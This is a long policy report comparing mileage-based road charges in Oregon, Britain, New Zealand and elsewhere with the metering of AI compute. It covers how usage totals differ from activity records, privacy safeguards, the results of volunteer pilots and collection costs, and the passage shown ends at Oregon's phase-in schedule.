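# Metering AI compute and usage without mass surveillance: lessons from charging drivers by the mile

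## What is being metered on roads and in data centres

A road usage charge, or mileage-based user fee, is a fee drivers pay for each mile or kilometre they drive. Governments turn to it because fuel taxes raise less money from efficient cars and none from electric ones. Compute metering measures how much computing work a company or person does to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written rules that depend on this measurement, and some proposals would extend it to everyday use of AI.

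People object to both kinds of metering because an instrument that counts how much they use can also record what they do. Road agencies have had longer to work on this problem. According to the Oregon Department of Transportation's *Transportation Funding in Oregon*, the state opened the first voluntary road usage charge in the United States in 2015. It will phase in a mandatory charge for electric and hybrid cars from July 2027.

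### Why road agencies want to count miles

The fuel tax is a crude mileage meter. People who drive more burn more fuel and pay more tax, yet the government learns nothing about individual drivers. In the United States, it collects federal fuel taxes from producers and importers, as Hoskins, Letzelter and Unruh explain in *Mileage-Based User Fees* (2026), a student policy brief for the Vermont Senate.

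Fuel tax under-measures driving as cars become more efficient. Oregon charges 40 cents a gallon. At 21 miles to the gallon, the state's average in 2016, drivers pay about 1.9 cents a mile. At 25, roughly the average now, they pay 1.6 cents, and drivers of electric cars pay nothing. Fuel consumption in Oregon peaked in 2018, but revenue kept rising for some years because the legislature kept raising the rate. Revenue has now started to fall, and is down 2.2% in 2026 against the first nine months of 2025. The figures come from Z100 Portland's *Declining Gas Tax Revenue* (2026), a radio station's copy of a state transport department statement, which attributes part of the drop to this year's jump in fuel prices.

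Britain expects a much steeper fall in fuel duty. The UK government's *Consultation on the introduction of Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* forecast that receipts would fall to some £12 billion, about half their current level, by the 2030s. The government's 2026 response, *The introduction of Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)*, expects them to be near zero by 2050. From April 2028, drivers of electric cars in Britain will pay 3 pence a mile.

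The evidence that US fuel tax revenue is declining is more mixed than supporters of a mileage charge tend to suggest. The Reason Foundation's *Building public trust in mileage-based road funding* describes the fuel tax as "eroding fast" and cites a projected 31% drop in California's transport revenue over ten years. In early 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for Congress, also expected a decline, with fuel tax revenue peaking at $44.2 billion in 2026 and falling below $38 billion by 2035, according to Transportation for America's *New CBO projection accounting for Trump administration policies shows Americans will pay* (2026). Then the Trump administration changed emissions targets, and the $7,500 federal tax credit for electric cars ended. The CBO now expects petrol tax revenue to grow slightly over the decade, according to *Highway Trust Fund Revenues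 Grow Beyond Previous Projections*, from the road builders' association ARTBA.

In *Highway Trust Fund Accounts* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office projects that yearly receipts of the federal highway account will rise from $41.6 billion in 2026 to $46.6 billion in 2036, while spending will rise faster, from $62.2 billion to $74.4 billion. Congress has left the petrol tax at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, and inflation has cut its value by about half. In *Evaluating Federal Electric Vehicle Fee Equity and Highway Trust Fund Revenue*, Nelson and Rowangould (2026) used registration and mileage data for every vehicle in Vermont and found that inflation contributes much more than electric cars to the decline in revenue. A charge per mile would also lose value unless legislators indexed it to inflation.

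A per-mile charge restores the link between driving and paying. The alternatives that need no meter do this badly. Congress is considering a flat $130 annual fee for electric vehicles, as Scripps News' *Congress considers new $130 annual fee for electric vehicles* (2026) reports, but Nelson and Rowangould found that 80% of Vermont's petrol and diesel owners pay less than that in federal fuel tax. A tax on electricity at public charging stations misses home charging, which Hoskins and colleagues estimate makes up 83% of American charging. A per-mile charge avoids both problems but, unlike the fuel tax, requires a reading from each car.

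### Why governments want to count compute

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips, so it is like a speedometer reading, while total FLOP is like an odometer reading. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for international AI agreements, lists some limits on total FLOP and others on the speed of a cluster.

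Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by running large amounts of text through the model and adjusting the parameters after each batch. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. In both, the model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order set one at 10^26 FLOP, but a later order revoked it in January 2025.

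One reason to regulate compute is that nobody has found a way to build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, without a great deal of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the fullest statement of the case for regulating compute, reports that the amount used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Compute is also a more practical target than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to trace, because chips are physical objects that an inspector can count and an owner can stop others from using. Large clusters are also conspicuous: 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling.

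Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Much frontier work therefore runs on hardware owned by another company, which keeps records of what it rents out.

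Regulators count computing operations to estimate the risk an AI system poses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for compute thresholds, calls them a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk". Fuel use was also a proxy, for miles driven, and it became less accurate as engines improved. A FLOP threshold has the same weakness, since better algorithms get more capability out of each operation.

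### From a model's size to a rental bill

A simple rule gives the compute of a training run from two numbers:

C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. Processing each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, and for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only those parameters.

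Training a model with 500 billion parameters (N = 5 × 10^11) on 33 trillion tokens (D = 3.3 × 10^13) takes about 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 3.3 × 10^13 = 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is roughly the old American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Inference skips the adjustment step, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token, which is 10^12 FLOP for this model. After 10^14 tokens, the model has used as much compute for inference as for training. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and a service of that size would reach that total at 100,000 tokens per user, roughly the length of one novel. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference.

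Dividing a FLOP total by a chip's actual speed gives the chip time needed. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100 at 16-bit precision, and a utilisation of 40%, meaning it achieves 40% of that peak in practice. It then does 4 × 10^14 FLOP each second, so 10^26 FLOP would take it 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours. Spread over 30,000 such chips, the work would take about 96 days.

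An ordinary rental bill would show such a run, which would cost about $139 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use among the data that cloud companies already collect for billing and fraud detection, and rates this monitoring as deployable today. The main gap in this monitoring is that one provider's records leave out chips that the customer owns or rents elsewhere.

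The bill measures chip-hours more reliably than FLOP, because converting one to the other depends on an estimate of utilisation. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, multiplies the number of chips by running time, peak speed and utilisation, and arrives at about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP from some 88,000 chip-hours for its larger model. Using a flat utilisation of 30% instead of stage-by-stage figures would have cut that estimate by more than half. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the European Union accepts estimates based on a model's architecture or its hardware if the error is within 30%. A poor guess at utilisation can produce an error several times that large. The choice made no difference for *Thomson*, since both figures are far below 10^25 FLOP.

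A training run that used 30,000 chips for three months would stand out for nearly any customer. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, so the same run would occupy less than 2% of its fleet. The total on such a large customer's invoice shows that it could have trained the model, but not whether it did so or used the hours to answer requests.

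### Usage totals and activity records

A usage total is only a figure for how much somebody used in a period, measured in units such as miles, FLOP, chip-hours or tokens. An activity record contains data on what somebody did, where or when.

The British mileage charge is based on a usage total, the number of miles driven. Drivers will report an odometer reading once a year, and readings will be checked at the annual vehicle inspection. The UK government has ruled out charging by where people drive, to protect their privacy. British drivers will therefore also pay for miles driven in France, because an odometer does not record location. To subtract those miles, the tax office would need an activity record such as a GPS trace, which would also reveal visits to clinics and churches. Ministers decided that driving abroad makes up too small a share of the total to justify collecting such records.

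Companies that sell access to an AI model usually charge by the token. The token count on the invoice is a usage total, while the text of the prompts is an activity record. A question about a breast lump and a request for a limerick may use the same number of tokens, and the company needs only that number to bill for them.

How often a meter reports affects privacy as much as what it counts, because frequent readings can form a record of a person's activity even if they contain only numbers. One mileage figure a year reveals almost nothing, but a figure for every minute shows when the car left home and when it came back. Similarly, a minute-by-minute token count shows when a person was at their desk.

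### Where the comparison fails

Writers on compute governance mostly use the control of nuclear material as their model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likens compute to uranium, and Ansari argues that hardware meters should meet the standard of International Atomic Energy Agency inspections. The comparison with road charging does not come from that literature and holds only in part.

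Mileage meters threaten the privacy of millions of people, whereas compute thresholds target a handful of large firms, which have lawyers and auditors and are more likely to worry about trade secrets. The privacy lessons of road charging still apply to AI, because broader meters would cover many more users. Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues, so a meter on every rented chip would cover many customers who will never train a frontier model. A meter on the everyday use of models would cover a billion or more private individuals, and the road experience bears most directly on that kind of meter.

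The two systems also have different purposes. A road usage charge is meant to raise money, so if 3% of miles go unrecorded, the agency loses about 3% of its revenue and can absorb the loss. Compute oversight is meant to reduce risk, and a system that detects 97% of large training runs may still miss a dangerous one. Road schemes can therefore use cheap meters that miss some miles, but an AI regulator may not be able to accept similar gaps.

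The most troublesome difference will be in the units. For a road tax, one mile is much like another, and the UK government saw no good reason to distinguish between types of journey. Equal amounts of compute, however, can serve very different purposes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how Google uses its chips to train its Gemini models, support other internal work and run its cloud customers' workloads. The uses of inference vary even more, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes that some requests, or some users, could pose far higher risks than others for the same compute. Mileage is all a road agency needs to bill a driver. A regulator can use a compute total to decide where to look, but may then want to see the code, the data or the prompts.

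## How mileage meters work and what each one reveals

Every way of charging by the mile has to produce a usage total, but some also create an activity record. In several American programmes, the data goes first to an account manager, a private company that reads a driver's mileage, sends the bill and passes only limited data to the state. The table lists the main methods, roughly from least to most revealing.

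| Method | What it collects | Who receives it | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat annual fee | Nothing about driving | Nobody | Charge by distance |
| Estimate from fuel use | The car's identity and the fuel bought | Fuel station, possibly the tax agency | Cover electric cars |
| Odometer reading | A running total, monthly or yearly | Account manager or state | Exempt miles driven elsewhere, or price congestion |
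| Plug-in device without GPS | Distance, often day by day | Account manager | Exempt miles driven elsewhere |
| Coarse location | Distance in each state or zone | Account manager | Price particular roads |
| Full GPS | Positions and times | Account manager | Reliably tell private roads from public ones |
| Carmaker's data link | Odometer readings, sometimes much more | Carmaker, then account manager | Depends on what the carmaker shares |

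### Meters that do not know where the car is

Once Oregon's per-mile charge becomes mandatory, owners who do not want a meter can pay a flat $340 a year instead, according to the Oregon Department of Transportation's *Oregon's Road Usage Charge Program* (2026). At the current rate of 2 cents a mile, $340 pays for 17,000 miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year will pay an extra $140 to avoid metering, while someone who drives 30,000 will save $260. Because the flat fee saves heavy drivers money, the number of people who choose it will be a poor measure of how many care about privacy.

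Fuel purchases can give a rough mileage figure. The National Academies' *Implementable Strategies for Shifting to Direct Usage-Based Charges for Transportation Funding* (2009) describes a system in which each car carries a radio tag and each fuel pump has a reader. The station's computer looks up the car's official fuel economy and multiplies it by the gallons sold, so 12 gallons for a car rated at 25 miles to the gallon count as 300 miles. It then adds the mileage charge to the bill and subtracts the fuel tax. Drivers who break the tag pay fuel tax as before, so they have little reason to tamper with it.

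These estimates are inaccurate because real fuel economy differs from the official rating. The error is worst for plug-in hybrids, whose petrol use depends on how often the owner charges the battery. Fully electric cars never visit the pump, so this method cannot estimate their mileage. The National Academies considered the privacy concerns minimal because the system cannot follow a journey. This seems to understate them a little, since a station that stores each car's identity has a dated list of that car's visits, which reveals more than a yearly odometer reading would.

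Cars already have an odometer that counts every mile. In a pilot run by the Eastern Transportation Coalition, a group of eastern US states, drivers who chose this method entered their reading once a month and uploaded a photo of the dashboard, according to the coalition's *Mileage-Reporting Options* (2023). The reading contains no location, but phones often store the time and place in the photo file unless the user or the app removes them.

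An odometer's main problem is that it counts miles the state may have no right to charge for. Oregon lets drivers without GPS claim these back once a year, on a form where they write down their mileage before leaving the state and after returning. The Oregon Department of Transportation's *FAQ* describes this as an honour system. The Reason Foundation's *Privacy protections are key to establishing public trust in mileage-based user fees* adds that yearly or quarterly readings lead to larger bills, which may be hard on poorer drivers, and that disputes are harder to settle. A driver who thinks the total is wrong has no list of trips to check it against.

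A plug-in device saves the driver from reporting anything. It fits into the diagnostic socket that has been standard in American cars since 1996 and reads the car's speed at short intervals. It multiplies each speed by the length of the interval to get a distance, then adds up the distances. In Oregon's 2012–13 pilot, such devices measured mileage to within about 3% of the odometer reading.

A plug-in device without GPS is no better than an odometer at separating one state's miles from another's. But it can report every day, so it reveals more than an odometer without making the bill any fairer. It also often cannot read the diagnostic socket in electric cars, which use the socket differently. The options that the Oregon Department of Transportation presented in July 2026 do not include such a device. Drivers there who want to avoid GPS can now send photographs or use the carmaker's data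 link.

### What location adds

A GPS receiver cannot track anyone by itself. It calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites, and it sends nothing back to them. As the Reason Foundation explains, the privacy risk comes from a second radio, usually a mobile phone connection, that sends the results out of the car.

A device that counts Oregon and Washington miles separately needs its location only long enough to determine which total to increase. It could then delete the location and send the two totals. Oregon tried something close to this in 2006 and 2007, with devices that kept a mileage total for each zone and did not store or send individual positions or trips.

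Most later programmes used smaller, cheaper devices that send location data to a company for processing. According to the Reason Foundation, devices that do the whole calculation on board are bulky and expensive, and carmakers often restrict access to the computers already in their cars. A driver may therefore hand over a full record of the month's journeys just to establish how many miles were driven out of state. Cryptographers have designed toll meters that avoid this disclosure, but Oregon's programme relies on legal rules instead.

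The National Academies also considered using mobile phone masts to locate cars. A mast can place a car in a zone but not on a particular road. That is precise enough to divide revenue between states or to charge more in a city at rush hour. The phone company would still learn which masts the device had used.

How much location data a meter must collect depends on the pricing rule. The Road User Fee Task Force's *Report to the Oregon Legislative Assembly* (2021) describes three rules that Oregon began testing around Portland that year. One added a fee for every mile driven inside the metropolitan boundary, so the meter needs to record only the total miles driven there. Another used two areas with different rates and hours, so the meter also needs a clock. The third charged drivers extra if they used certain main roads for less than five miles, to keep those roads clear for longer trips. That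 rule requires the meter to record where each car joined and left the road. An AI rule that treated training and inference differently would also need more than a total of compute used.

GPS can be accurate enough for tax. The Oregon Audits Division reviewed EROAD, a commercial system for the state's weight-mile tax on heavy trucks, and found it accurate and reliable in a test with 30 trucks that covered about 300,000 miles in two months. But when Oregon prepared its programme for cars, it could not get GPS to distinguish private roads from public ones, because positions drifted and the state had no clear definition of a private road.

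A carmaker's built-in data link, often called telematics, is harder to rank by how much it reveals, because the car may record far more than the road programme needs to collect. The carmaker may hold that record whether or not the state charges by the mile. In the TETC pilot, drivers authorised the account manager to receive automatic odometer readings. Oregon's version also works without GPS data, so it cannot credit out-of-state miles. From odometer readings alone, the agency learns no more than it would from a photograph of the odometer, though the readings may arrive more often.

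### One month in Oregon's programme

Suppose the owner of an electric car joins OReGO, Oregon's road usage charge programme, and chooses a GPS device. In June, she drives 1,000 miles, 200 of them in Washington. The device sends distance and location to the company that manages her account. The company leaves out the Washington miles and charges her 2 cents for each of the other 800, or $16 for June. Some companies send bills monthly and others quarterly.

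A petrol car needs one more step because its owner has already paid fuel tax. If the car is rated at 30 miles to the gallon, the account manager assumes that 800 miles took 26.7 gallons and credits the owner 40 cents per gallon, or $10.67. The owner then pays $5.33. This is the fuel-based estimate in reverse, and it spares drivers from keeping receipts. Oregon law does not let the credit exceed the charge.

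The account manager then sends the money and the mileage to the state. Official descriptions of the data the state receives conflict. The Road User Fee Task Force told legislators that it was "aggregated and anonymized data only", and a leaflet from the Oregon Department of Transportation (2023) also calls the data anonymous. But the department's *FAQ* says that it receives total miles by vehicle identification number, which is unique to each car. The state also registers the car, so it can look up the owner. The June total is therefore not anonymous, although it does protect the driver's privacy by leaving out routes.

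The state therefore knows who drove and how far, while the account manager also knows where. This keeps the location record out of government files, but a company still holds it and may want to use it to sell other services. A cloud company could play a similar role for compute by passing on only totals. However, it would be less neutral than an account manager because it sells the compute it would be measuring.

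### What Oregon law protects

Oregon's legislature wrote privacy rules into the programme from the start, after consultations that included the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union. The law requires at least one way of reporting mileage without GPS, according to the Oregon Department of Transportation leaflet. Under the Oregon Administrative Rules' *Confidentiality*, account managers may disclose personal data only to recipients the statute permits, including anyone the driver has expressly approved. A driver who refuses approval keeps her contract.

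According to the Reason Foundation, police need a court warrant in an authorised criminal investigation to get drivers' data. It argues that subpoenas in civil cases, such as a divorce or an insurance dispute, should not be enough, and credits Oregon with putting these protections into its statute.

The best-known safeguard, set out in the Oregon Administrative Rules, requires account managers to destroy the data within 30 days of processing the payment, settling any dispute over the bill or investigating any failure to comply, whichever comes last. If the company finishes processing the payment for June on 20 July, it can keep the record of a trip on 1 June until 19 August, 79 days after the trip. With quarterly billing and the same payment date, it could keep the record of a trip on 1 April for 140 days. A dispute that ended on 1 October would extend the deadline to 31 October.

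The rule covers records of location and daily use. It does not require anyone to destroy the monthly or quarterly totals, which the state needs to check the tax. Three exceptions allow companies to keep the more revealing records for longer:

- A commercial account manager may keep and use them if the driver consents.
- If a driver applies for a fuel tax refund, the 30 days start when the state issues the cheque, or after any later dispute or investigation.
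- Any account manager may keep them for traffic management and research once it has removed the personal details.

The last exception is the weakest point in the rule, because a location record that starts from the same house every morning can identify the driver even without a name. Consent can also give more people access to the data than drivers may expect when they sign up. In a project under a 2016 federal grant, the Oregon Department of Transportation planned to ask drivers, through their account managers, to share with its researchers the kind of detail that the programme normally keeps from the state: daily mileage, the start and end times of each day's travel and the vehicle's number.

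Drivers can inspect their data, ask for corrections and demand the deletion of anything the company has kept too long. The company has five business days to respond. These rights help only drivers who suspect a problem, since a driver who never asks will not know whether the company deleted the data on time.

### Compulsory charges elsewhere

OReGO has been voluntary so far and had only 1,160 vehicles in June 2026. Governments that charge whole classes of cars mostly rely on odometers. Hawaii reads them at the annual safety inspection, and will make its charge compulsory for electric cars in 2028 and for all light vehicles by 2033, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Seek Off Ramps to Fuel Taxes as Pump Prices Soar*. Iceland has charged electric cars by the kilometre since January 2024 and extended the charge to petrol and diesel cars in 2026. Owners submit odometer readings online.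 The government bills them for estimated driving and corrects the amount when a new reading arrives.

New Zealand has the longest experience with charging drivers by distance. Owners of diesel, electric and heavy vehicles pay road user charges, while drivers of petrol cars pay a fuel tax of about 70 cents a litre, according to a statement by the transport minister, Chris Bishop, reported by Regfollower. Owners of light vehicles buy distance in advance, in blocks of 1,000 kilometres. The odometer shows when they need more, so the state does not have to know where or when they drove.

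Bishop wants to move all 3.5 million light vehicles to the charge, and prepayment would be a nuisance at that scale. Current law allows other ways to pay only for vehicles with electronic distance recorders, and nobody has set up another payment method. His bill would remove the recorder requirement, according to the first-reading speech in Scoop's *Land Transport (Revenue) Amendment Bill*. Drivers could then pay afterwards, as they do for electricity, without necessarily fitting a more revealing meter.

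The bill would also allow for private sellers, similar to Oregon's account managers. The New Zealand Transport Agency is now both the main seller and the regulator, and potential competitors told the government that this discourages them. In August 2026, the New Zealand Parliament's *Land Transport (Revenue) Amendment Bill* (2026) was still awaiting its third reading. In Highways News' *New Zealand sets out next steps on replacing petrol tax*, Bishop also describes plans to combine the charge with tolls and time-of-use pricing in one payment. Those extra charges depend on where and when people drive, so a combined invoice would contain information that an odometer can't supply.

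Britain's charge on electric cars will be part of the existing annual vehicle tax. Along with the yearly odometer reading, the owner will give the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency a mileage estimate for the year ahead. In one example from the UK government, a driver expects to drive 5,000 miles and pays £150, then drives 4,000 and carries the other 1,000 miles forward as credit. Someone who drives more than expected can top up during the year or pay the difference at the end.

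The annual inspection that checks these readings, the MOT, starts in most of the UK only when a car is three years old. The government proposed extra mileage checks for newer cars but dropped them after its consultation. It will instead rely on owners' readings until the first MOT, when it will correct any errors. It will have the power to order an earlier check if it suspects fraud.

Because the UK government has ruled out charging by location, drivers will also pay for miles driven abroad. The government's 2026 consultation response puts these at about 2% of total mileage. For an average driver who covers 8,000 miles a year, that is 160 miles, or £4.80, but someone who takes a 2,000-mile driving holiday in Spain will pay £60 for it.

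The government is less definite about an optional service that would read mileage through a car's own data link. Many respondents wanted it to exclude location, journey history and driving behaviour. The government replied that it would seek only data that supports the running of the tax, within data protection law. Since the tax needs only mileage, this should exclude location for now. But if ministers decided to refund miles driven abroad, location data would support the running of the tax too.

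Britain has no account managers between drivers and the state. It has little need for them, because a yearly odometer reading contains no location data for a private company to withhold from the state. The government does not treat the mileage total as secret either. According to the UK government's *Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026), mileage from MOT inspections is already available online for most cars. An official enquiry page will also show how many miles an owner has paid for, so that buyers of used cars can compare that number with the odometer.

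### What collection costs

Fuel tax is cheap to collect because governments deal with a small number of fuel companies. A 2009 National Academies study put the cost at typically less than 1% of revenue, and at about $1 million a year in Oregon. A mileage charge requires an account for every car. The study cites a 2002 estimate that a central billing office for Oregon's three million drivers would cost about $50 million a year, including $18 million to print and mail monthly bills.

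That is about $17 a driver. Someone who drives 12,000 miles at today's rate of 2 cents a mile pays $240, so collection would cost 7% of that, or 4% to 5% without paper bills. This is a rough estimate because it compares 2002 costs with a 2026 rate. Wages have risen since 2002, but sending data has become much cheaper.

Small programmes cost far more per car than large ones. Oregon spent $2.3 million running OReGO from July 2015 to December 2016, when it had about 1,200 vehicles. Even if all of them had been enrolled throughout and driven 12,000 miles a year, the charge of 1.5 cents a mile would have raised only about $330,000 before fuel tax credits. Most of the spending went on systems and staff that could have served many more drivers, so this ratio of cost to revenue is a poor forecast for a compulsory charge, but it does show why a voluntary programme with a thousand cars cannot pay for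 itself.

The National Academies estimated that plug-in meters with a mobile connection would cost $50 each, or $12.5 billion for the 250 million vehicles then in the United States, plus about $1 a year per vehicle for sending data. It expected both device and data prices to fall. A charge based on odometer readings avoids these costs and can use existing inspections and tax renewals.

The UK government expects its two vehicle agencies to incur costs running its mileage charge but hasn't said how much. It forecasts revenue of £1.1 billion from 5.6 million vehicles in 2028–29, or just under £200 each. Fuel tax costs 1% of its revenue to collect. To match that, the agencies would have to handle each vehicle's readings, payments, refunds and disputes for about £2 a year.

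## What opt-in pilots and public opposition showed

Oregon tested mileage charging on volunteers for almost 20 years before it passed a law to make the charge compulsory. Most of the volunteers were content, but many people outside the trials objected to being tracked, paying more, or both. A trial of compute reporting would have the same problem, because those who agree to a meter may differ from those who refuse one.

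### Oregon's first two pilots

The first pilot ran for a year from April 2006, with 285 vehicles, 299 drivers and two petrol stations in Portland. When a driver filled up, a reader at the station collected the mileage for each pricing zone from the car's GPS device and subtracted the previous reading. The till added the mileage fee to the bill and took off the fuel tax.

*Oregon's Road Usage Charge* (Jones and Bock, 2017), the state transport department's own account, reports that 91% of participants said at the end of the pilot that they would keep paying the fee if the state extended it. Charging by zone also cut driving at peak times by 22%. But public opposition stalled the plan. People feared for their privacy, especially because of the GPS devices, and disliked the cost of running a new tax. Some thought it unfair to poorer drivers, and many rural drivers pointed out that they have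 to travel further for the same services.

The privacy fears arose even though the devices kept only zone totals, which reveal less than the location data that Oregon's GPS option now collects. The National Academies' *Relevant Programs, Proposals, and Studies*, a review of early distance charges, attributes such fears partly to poorly informed press reports and recommends more public education. That is probably right, but drivers also have no easy way to check what a sealed box transmits. Similarly, volunteers in Oregon's second pilot believed the readings were accurate, but several said they had no way of knowing.

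The Oregon Department of Transportation (ODOT) came to think the lack of choice was part of the problem. In ODOT's *Road Usage Charge Pilot Program 2013 & Per-Mile Charge Policy in Oregon* (2014), James Whitty, who ran the work, notes that the iPhone appeared a few months after the first pilot ended. People who could now choose their own devices and apps had little reason to accept a GPS box the government had picked. The department therefore redesigned the scheme around a choice of meters and private account managers.

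It tested the new design on 88 drivers from Oregon, Washington and Nevada between November 2012 and March 2013. They could choose a plug-in device with or without GPS, a smartphone app with location tracking they could switch off, or a flat fee of $45 a month. At the pilot's rate of 1.56 cents a mile, the flat fee saved money only for people who drove more than about 2,900 miles a month, so few had a financial reason to choose it. Most participants thought the system protected their privacy at least as well as credit cards and mobile phones do, which is a modest standard because both leave detailed records of where people have been.

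Eight of the 88 drivers were state legislators. In 2013 Oregon's legislature considered a compulsory charge for cars rated at 55 miles to the gallon or more, but its supporters could not find the supermajority they needed in the Senate. Mainly for that reason, legislators passed a voluntary programme instead, by 24 votes to 6 in the Senate and 47 to 13 in the House.

### Trials in other states

Neither Oregon pilot gives a reliable measure of how opinion changed, because the published results describe what participants thought at the end. Between 2008 and 2010, the University of Iowa fitted GPS-based meters to the cars of about 2,650 volunteers in 12 parts of the United States, and asked their views before and after. Roughly 40% viewed mileage charging favourably at the start, and about 70% did at the end. Experience seems to have reassured many of them, but all of them had been willing to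 drive with a GPS meter. Drivers who would have refused one might have been harder to persuade.

California's first pilot ran for nine months from July 2016, with more than 5,000 vehicles. It simulated the payments, so participants experienced having a meter without paying real bills. Researchers can learn something about attitudes to tracking from such a trial, but much less about attitudes to the tax.

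Utah and Virginia, like Oregon, set up voluntary programmes that charge real money. Owners of electric and other efficient cars in Utah and Virginia owe an annual fee, but they can choose to pay by the mile instead, up to the same amount, so joining may save them money at no financial risk. Virginia's programme has attracted many times as many cars as Oregon's, which suggests that weak incentives, as well as worries about privacy, kept Oregon's numbers down.

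Hawaii used a federal grant for a three-year demonstration that began with the odometer readings its vehicle inspectors already took, and planned to try smartphones and in-car devices later. It then adopted a charge for electric cars. Owners pay either $8 for every 1,000 miles, capped at $50, or a flat $50 a year, according to The Hill. They reach the cap at 6,250 miles, so someone who drives 5,000 miles would pay $10 more by choosing the flat fee. The choice reveals little about how much drivers value privacy, since inspectors read the odometer every year anyway. Otherwise, Hawaii would be a better place than Oregon to find out what people will pay to avoid a meter, because no driver can save money by choosing the flat fee.

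### Why three-quarters of Oregon's volunteers chose GPS

Privacy dominated the debate over Oregon's voluntary programme, OReGO, and legislators insisted on a way to report mileage without GPS. *Is Privacy Overrated as a Concern for Mileage Fees?* (Dawid, 2016) reported that a year after the launch, more than 75% of the volunteers had chosen a device with GPS. The programme had 849 active volunteers at the time.

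In a random sample of 849 drivers, the figure would be accurate to within about three percentage points. But these drivers had selected themselves. Call the share of drivers who volunteered s, and the share of volunteers who chose GPS g. Without any information about the drivers who stayed out, the share of all drivers who would choose GPS, P, could lie anywhere in this range:

sg ≤ P ≤ sg + (1 − s)

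Oregon has roughly three million drivers, so the volunteers were about 0.03% of them. With 75% of the volunteers choosing GPS, the share of all drivers who would choose it could be anything from 0.02% to 99.99%. The lower limit assumes that none of the other drivers would choose GPS, and the upper limit assumes that all of them would.

Neither extreme is plausible, but a fairly ordinary difference between volunteers and other people would be enough to produce the Oregon figure. Suppose 3,000 of every 10,000 drivers are comfortable with GPS, and 0.7% of them volunteer, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The programme then gets 21 volunteers who are comfortable with GPS and 7 who are not. Three-quarters of its volunteers choose GPS, although 70% of drivers would rather not use it.

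The options also differed in more than GPS. When OReGO opened, the two commercial account managers supplied devices with GPS and offered extras, such as engine diagnostics and help finding a parked car. The device without GPS came from the state's own account manager and had no extras. A driver who wanted the extras, or preferred to deal with a private company, had to take GPS. Drivers with GPS also weren't charged for miles driven in other states. No company offered odometer photographs yet, so people who wanted no device had no option.

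Some volunteers joined for the money. The programme charged 1.5 cents a mile and credited the fuel tax of 30 cents a gallon, so a car that got 20 mpg broke even. The owner of a 15-mpg pickup who drove 12,000 miles owed $180 and received a credit of $240, a gain of $60. At the end of 2016, 231 of the 800 active vehicles were rated below 17 mpg, and their owners could expect a refund. But 272, about a third, were rated at 22 mpg or more, so their owners had volunteered to pay more tax. Gains and losses almost cancelled out, and the programme's net revenue in its first year was $842.77.

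The state changed these incentives in 2019, when it stopped refunding drivers whose fuel tax exceeded their mileage charge and extended a waiver of registration fees for cars rated at 40 mpg or better, according to ODOT's *Road User Fee Task Force*. After that, the owner of a pickup with poor fuel economy had little to gain by joining, while the owner of a hybrid had more. Who volunteers therefore depends partly on what the programme offers, so a figure from 2016 may not describe the volunteers of 2026.

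Of the 1,307 vehicles that had enrolled by December 2016, about 39% were no longer active. Some of these losses occurred because Verizon Telematics, one of the commercial companies, had pulled out that October. In surveys, more than 90% of volunteers said that signing up was easy, but this reflects how well the website worked and is little evidence of whether people accept the tax.

The GPS figure shows that some people will accept a location meter and trade location data for convenience, at least with a private company. The nearly 25% who turned GPS down are probably more relevant to planning a compulsory scheme, because they were comfortable enough with metering to volunteer and still did not want to share their location. If other drivers are warier than the volunteers, a larger share of them would probably want a method without GPS.

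### How Oregon's charge became compulsory

The 2019 law also removed OReGO's 5,000-vehicle limit, which enrolment had never approached. "We had 1,000 volunteers for 10 years," Whitty says in ENR's *Road User Fee Program in Oregon Might Become Mandatory in 2027*. He expects the compulsory programme to enrol hundreds of thousands of vehicles.

Governor Tina Kotek signed the law that creates it, House Bill 3991, on 7 November 2025. It phases the charge in by type of vehicle:

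| Start date | Vehicles | When the owner joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Electric cars already on the road | At the next registration renewal |
| 1 January 2028 | New electric cars | At purchase |
| 1 July 2028 | Hybrids and plug-in hybrids, new and existing | At purchase or renewal |

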